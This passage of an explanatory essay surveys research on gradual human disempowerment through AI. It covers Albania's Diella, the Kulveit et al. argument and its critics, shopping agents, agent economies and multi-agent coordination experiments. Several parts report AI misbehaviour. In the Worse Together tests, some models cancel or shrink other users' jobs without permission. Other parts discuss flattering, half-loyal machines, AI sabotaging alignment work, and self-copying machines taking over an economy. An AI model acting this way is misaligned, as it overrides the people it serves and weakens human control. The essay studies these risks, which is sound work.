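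Prosecutors began investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse its director and deputy director of rigging other tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that the courts had not indicted anyone by August 2026 and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. If true, the accusations still undermine Rama's promise, because the people who maintain a program, write its specifications or control its data can be bribed even though the program cannot.

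Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The government says Diella's decisions will be open to audit, which would help a losing bidder show that a score was wrong, but not if the bidder was too frightened to appeal.

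## Dependence: how people could lose control without choosing to

A prime minister who appoints a machine, or a bank that buys scoring software, chooses to delegate and can in principle change course. But many such choices, each sensible by itself, could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as machines replace them, without any machine seizing or even seeking power.

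### Institutions that need people

The argument depends on an explanation of why governments and companies do roughly what people want. Voting and consumer choice are part of the explanation, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Ideologies also need living people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

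From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people.
2. Machines become cheaper or better substitutes, so institutions need people less.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in their decisions fall behind rivals that don't.
4. People have less to spend and can no longer strike to much effect, so their votes and purchases have less influence.
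5. A loss in one area causes losses in others. A company that has replaced its workers can use the profits to lobby against laws that protect workers, and to persuade the public that such laws are outdated.
6. In the end, people can't get institutions to change course, although nobody planned this.

All of this could happen even if every machine did what its owner asked. The competitive pressure is the same one the hypothetical bank faced when a rival dropped its human checks and got ten times the output. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for software. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes it harder to do without the machines later.

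### A government that stops needing income tax

Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, €60 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If it cancels an election and everybody strikes for a month, it loses €5 billion of those taxes, plus other revenue because companies have to close. Fifteen years later, machines do most of the work. The government still raises €100 billion, but only €6 billion of it comes from taxes on people's work. The same strike would now cost it €0.5 billion of those taxes, and most companies would stay open. The constitution hasn't changed and people still have the vote, but ignoring them would cost the government much less.

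A government that depends less on its citizens also has less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines might remove that check.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would protect people from poverty by making them depend on the state. Citizens would lose the leverage they had when their taxes funded the government, and the government could threaten to stop the payments.

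Their evidence is the rentier state, a government funded by something other than its people's work, usually oil. Such governments tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. It had elections, courts and unions before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily, so its example is most reassuring for countries that start from the same position. Even oil states, though, need human officials and soldiers, so a fully automated government may be able to ignore its citizens more than they can.

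Elections could continue even as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the result as a society where people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to optimization processes that don't need their participation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even food and energy. The tax example leads only to relative disempowerment. For it to become absolute, people would also have to lose their property, or be priced out of land and energy by machines.

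### Would owners and loyal machines keep control?

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of the argument. If people stop earning wages, that income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default those owners are people. Competition may push owners out of day-to-day decisions, but it doesn't force them to give up ownership, because an owner can let her AI make as much money for her as possible without supervising it. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The essay therefore predicts that power will pass to a few people rather than to machines.

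Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They cite the argument that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth isn't enough to keep power when new ones grow quickly. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so it fits the critic's prediction at least as well as that of Kulveit and colleagues.

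But ownership is only formal authority, and an owner who never checks what her AI does with her money is trusting it to act in her interest. The critic accepts this, but thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned machines or end with a few people holding power. If machines are well aligned, he sees nothing wrong with giving them decisions they make better than we do, and he thinks everyone could have an AI that represents them politically.

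The two sides disagree less here than they seem to, since Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates that speak for people among their possible remedies. But they deny that loyal AI would be enough. AIs that loyally serve their own companies may all lobby against the same tax, and each country's loyal military AI may recommend automating the army before a rival does.

The critic thinks the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China could stop such a race. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, they could punish anyone who broke an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned machines is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned machines. He calls this a rough view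 after a couple of days' work, and nobody has a good way to estimate such a ratio.

He also tried to build the best case for the other side. In his scenario, about 20 companies make leading AI models and hundreds of others adapt and sell them. The machines don't seek power, but they aren't fully loyal. Customers prefer machines that flatter them and help them get ahead of other people, and these customers gradually adopt beliefs that excuse this. People who insist on truthful machines and use them cautiously end up with a shrinking share of the economy. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubts that machines would stay half-loyal for long, because companies would set millions of them to work on alignment, and these would either solve the problem or be disloyal enough to sabotage the work.

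Many people would also dispute the argument's starting point, Kulveit and colleagues' claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If a government already ignores most of its citizens, their work hasn't protected them much, and they have less to lose. Such a government is also less likely to notice and correct the new problem. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim institutions satisfy people completely or treat them justly. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that even terrible regimes have had to keep enough people alive and willing to work.

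### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that people in these scenarios are mostly passive. Nearly all of the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe make matters worse. Jedlička expects people to resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand limits on AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and China's ruling party can control how companies deploy it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval that people start because they expect superhuman machines, and thinks it could come before any technological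 singularity.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which the whole world moves the same way without resistance. But Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Differences between countries may not help either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where citizens have the least influence.

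Dependence is also easiest to resist early, when the harm is least obvious. The critic who expects concentrated power argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But in the tax example, the direct cost of a strike to the government falls by nine-tenths over the same fifteen years in which people learn that they need to strike.

Researchers have begun to express the argument mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only give advice and that optimizes something other than the power of the person it advises. The person's reliance on the advice can change over time. One can then prove or disprove, under stated assumptions, that confining an AI to answering questions is safe. The model covers one person and one adviser, so it leaves out the competition and politics on which Kulveit and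 colleagues' argument largely depends.

### Letting software do the shopping

People can also become dependent through small conveniences, such as letting a program choose their insurance. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if AI agents search, bargain and buy for us. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets explains much about how we organize firms. Finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts take effort, and AI agents could do them at almost no cost. The singularity in the title concerns the cost of trading, and the chapter sets superintelligence aside.

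According to Shahidi and colleagues, people hand over such tasks either because the agent decides better or because it saves them a lot of effort while deciding about as well, or even worse. Suppose a woman can save €150 on home insurance by spending five hours comparing policies, and she values her time at €20 an hour. Her net gain is €50. If an agent finds a worse policy that saves only €110, but charges nothing and takes none of her time, she gains €110. She has good reason to delegate to a worse decision-maker, but next year she will know less about insurance because she didn't compare the policies herself.

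The benefits could be large. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and an agent wouldn't make that mistake or be swayed by a clever advertisement. It could start negotiating the rent for a summer house 18 months ahead, because doing so wouldn't keep it from other work. A job applicant could have it ask about maternity leave without revealing her interest. Agents could also make better matching systems practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as applicants and employers, so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But this requires everyone to rank a long list of options, which people rarely have the patience to do.

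An agent has to know what its user wants, which is easier in some markets than others. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, including the schools and the light in the kitchen. In a model by the economist Annie Liang, AI copies of people search an unlimited pool of other copies for a good match. If a match depends on enough qualities, even small errors in the copies make the result worse than meeting just two candidates in person.

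Some harms appear only when everybody uses agents. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 5 of 100 jobs, so that each employer gets 50 applications. If agents make applying effortless and everyone applies for every job, each employer gets 1,000. There are still only 100 jobs, but an applicant who sends only five applications is now at a disadvantage, and no employer can read all the applications without software, so no applicant or employer can easily go back alone.

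An agent may also work for someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent provided by a shopping platform to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. The agent is convenient and well suited to the platform, but the platform can use it to steer people toward products that earn the platform more. A person can bring her own agent instead, but the platform may slow it down or block it. Even her own agent might be free to use because advertisers pay for it.

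David Rothschild, an economist who commented on the chapter, expects people to have their own agents, which will talk directly to businesses' agents. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, he warns that platforms could prevent this by blocking outside agents from communicating with the platforms' own. He also thinks we should compare agents with real shoppers rather than all-knowing ones, because when an agent misreads what people want, they often weren't sure themselves.

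Rothschild distinguishes an agent that assists with a purchase from one that completes it, where a misunderstanding does more harm. He expects agents first to help with existing tasks, then to change how people spend their time, and finally to lead businesses to rebuild the whole process around them. By then, some markets might sell things for less than a cent and have no screens for people to use. That would probably be efficient, but people who wanted to do their own shopping again couldn't do it in those markets.

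### An economy of agents

Agents' mistakes can also distort prices, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*. If a thousand shoppers' agents each misjudge at random how much their users like a brand of coffee, the errors roughly cancel out. But if all the agents run on the same model and that model is biased toward one marketplace, demand there rises although nobody likes its coffee any better. Producers who rely on prices to learn what people want, as Hayek described, would then mistake the model's bias for consumer demand.

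A model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes takes this to an extreme. Machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This is close to the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, and it comes about through ordinary trade. The model shows that markets alone might not prevent such an outcome, but not how likely it is in a world where people can inspect machines and ban the ones that multiply.

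Hadfield and Koh also discuss who should pay when an agent does damage that its user couldn't foresee. One possibility is to make agents legal persons, like companies, so that people can sue them. An agent would then need assets in its own name to pay damages. The objection that people would own everything holds only while the law lets nobody else own property, and a reform meant to protect people from careless agents could start to change that law.

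They also ask who should decide last, using a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain may correct an error or add one. To compare decision-makers, divide the share of wrong decisions each one corrects by the share of right decisions it spoils. The one with the highest ratio should go last. Suppose a bank's loan manager corrects 40% of wrong decisions but spoils 4% of right ones, for a ratio of 10, while its software corrects 30% and spoils 1%, for a ratio of 30. The software should then go last.

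| Order | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|
| Software, then manager | 8.4% |
| Software alone | 7.9% |
| Manager, then software | 7.6% |

The manager is useful here only if she doesn't have the last word. Hadfield and Koh think people are still likely to be the better final decision-makers, but they don't think this is inevitable.

### How much people delegate so far

Individual users had handed over very little of this decision-making by late 2025, at least with their own money. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) collected 1.53 million prompts on all topics that 6,304 people in the United States and India had typed into ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The researchers split long sessions by subject and used a trained classifier to identify conversations about financial services, which made up 5.1% of the American total and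 6.3% of the Indian total. About half of the Americans and 44% of the Indians had at least one such conversation.

A second classifier sorted these conversations into 12 purposes, such as comparing products or planning for retirement. The researchers excluded one purpose, writing emails or code, and grouped the other 11 by how much authority the user gave the AI.

| What the user wanted | Example | US | India |
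|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "How does compound interest work?" | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Advice or analysis | "Should I refinance?" | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Action | "Auto-invest monthly" | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several purposes. Nearly all of the few requests for action came with precise instructions, mostly for budgeting and tracking spending. Almost nobody asked the AI to choose an investment and buy it.

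The figures for action come from only about 60 conversations. The researchers found so few real examples that they trained the classifier for this category mostly on artificial ones. In tests across all purposes, the classifier scored only about 71 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. The participants were paid volunteers and younger than the general population, and 89% of the Indian participants were under 35. In 2025 a chatbot usually couldn't move a user's money, so the study may reflect what people could delegate more than what they were willing to delegate.

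The advice matters more for control. A man who asks a chatbot whether to refinance his mortgage and does what it recommends still fills in the forms himself, but the chatbot may have had real authority over the decision. Bilal and colleagues can't tell how often this happened, because they didn't observe what people did next. Following advice also isn't a problem in itself, since a man who follows good advice about a mortgage he understands has lost nothing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, treats deference as disempowering only if it has certain effects, such as distorting a person's view of reality or leading to value judgments that aren't really theirs.

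Companies have gone much further than households. Software already sets many prices, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from German gas stations that it can keep prices above the competitive level without anyone agreeing to keep them there. They also note that automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, when about a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within 15 minutes.

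### When everyone has an agent

There is now some evidence on whether loyal agents produce a good result together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users' requests either to a single AI agent serving everyone, which they call a coordinator, or to a team in which each user had her own agent. They tested up to five recent models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The users wanted different things but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and a sensible compromise was always possible.

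The teams did worse in every setting, even when the agents could send each other messages. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging software changes | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details arriving in pieces | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

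In the fourth setting, agents placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The coordinator honored one user's request, such as to eat early because of medication, about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness was not the agents' only problem. As the number of teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. Agents booking meals often committed the group before reading a message that somebody had already sent. OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen often canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 never did. Yet groups with this kind of interference usually got better overall results.

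These findings support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that aligning each machine with its own user isn't enough. But the failures look like the result of poor organization rather than inevitable, and Paliskara and colleagues fixed several of them with small changes. Three extra instructions raised the clinic team's success across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Blocking a purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 meal and travel bookings that had previously failed. The experiments involved no real users and no money was at stake, so they can't show whether people would accept such rules.

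The fixes also carry a risk. A common fix for the shared budget was to put an extra agent in charge of the others, and the simplest was to have one agent for everybody. If societies do the same, whoever instructs that agent will have a great deal of power.

Small differences between AI agents can sometimes keep them from all making the same mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests over shared capacity. Given identical information, they tended to make the same choice. When each agent got a different number in its prompt, groups of Gemini agents completed an average of 7.25 of 8 jobs, up from 5.04. Giving all nine the same number did little for Gemini and made another model do worse than it did with no number. A third model ignored the numbers. This is a small-scale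 example of the shared mistakes that worry Hadfield and Koh, and it suggests that an economy in which everyone uses the same agent would be easier to disrupt.

### Signs of a point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people are losing by measuring the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and how much elections still influence what governments do. But they don't establish where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the idea still needs a clear formal definition, and suggests following the same systems over several years to detect a decline before people have given up their authority.

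The hypothetical bank shows why the machines' share of decisions is a poor guide. Suppose the bank needs 100 loan officers to lend without its software, and can survive for one year while it rebuilds its staff. Each remaining officer can train two new ones in that year. With $n$ officers left, it will have $3n$ at the end, so it can recover if

$$3n \geq 100$$

With 34 loan officers left, the bank can still go back to having people make its loans. When one of them retires, it can't unless it hires officers from competitors, which may have let theirs go too. The software makes every loan before and after that retirement, and the bank's profits don't change that day.

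A better test is to try working without the software again. A bank could do this at one branch for a month every year, and a government could do it at a benefits office. If restoring normal service takes longer each year, and that time approaches how long the institution can hold out without normal service, people are losing control even if the software works perfectly. A successful trial shows that this particular delegation is still reversible, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if every bank had to give up its software at once.

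For a whole country, the test is whether the government changes course when people demand it, particularly once it no longer needs their taxes. A single failure wouldn't prove much, because voters often don't get what they want when they disagree with each other or with powerful interests. It would be much more alarming if voters, legislators and the owners of the machines all wanted to reverse a decision but couldn't.
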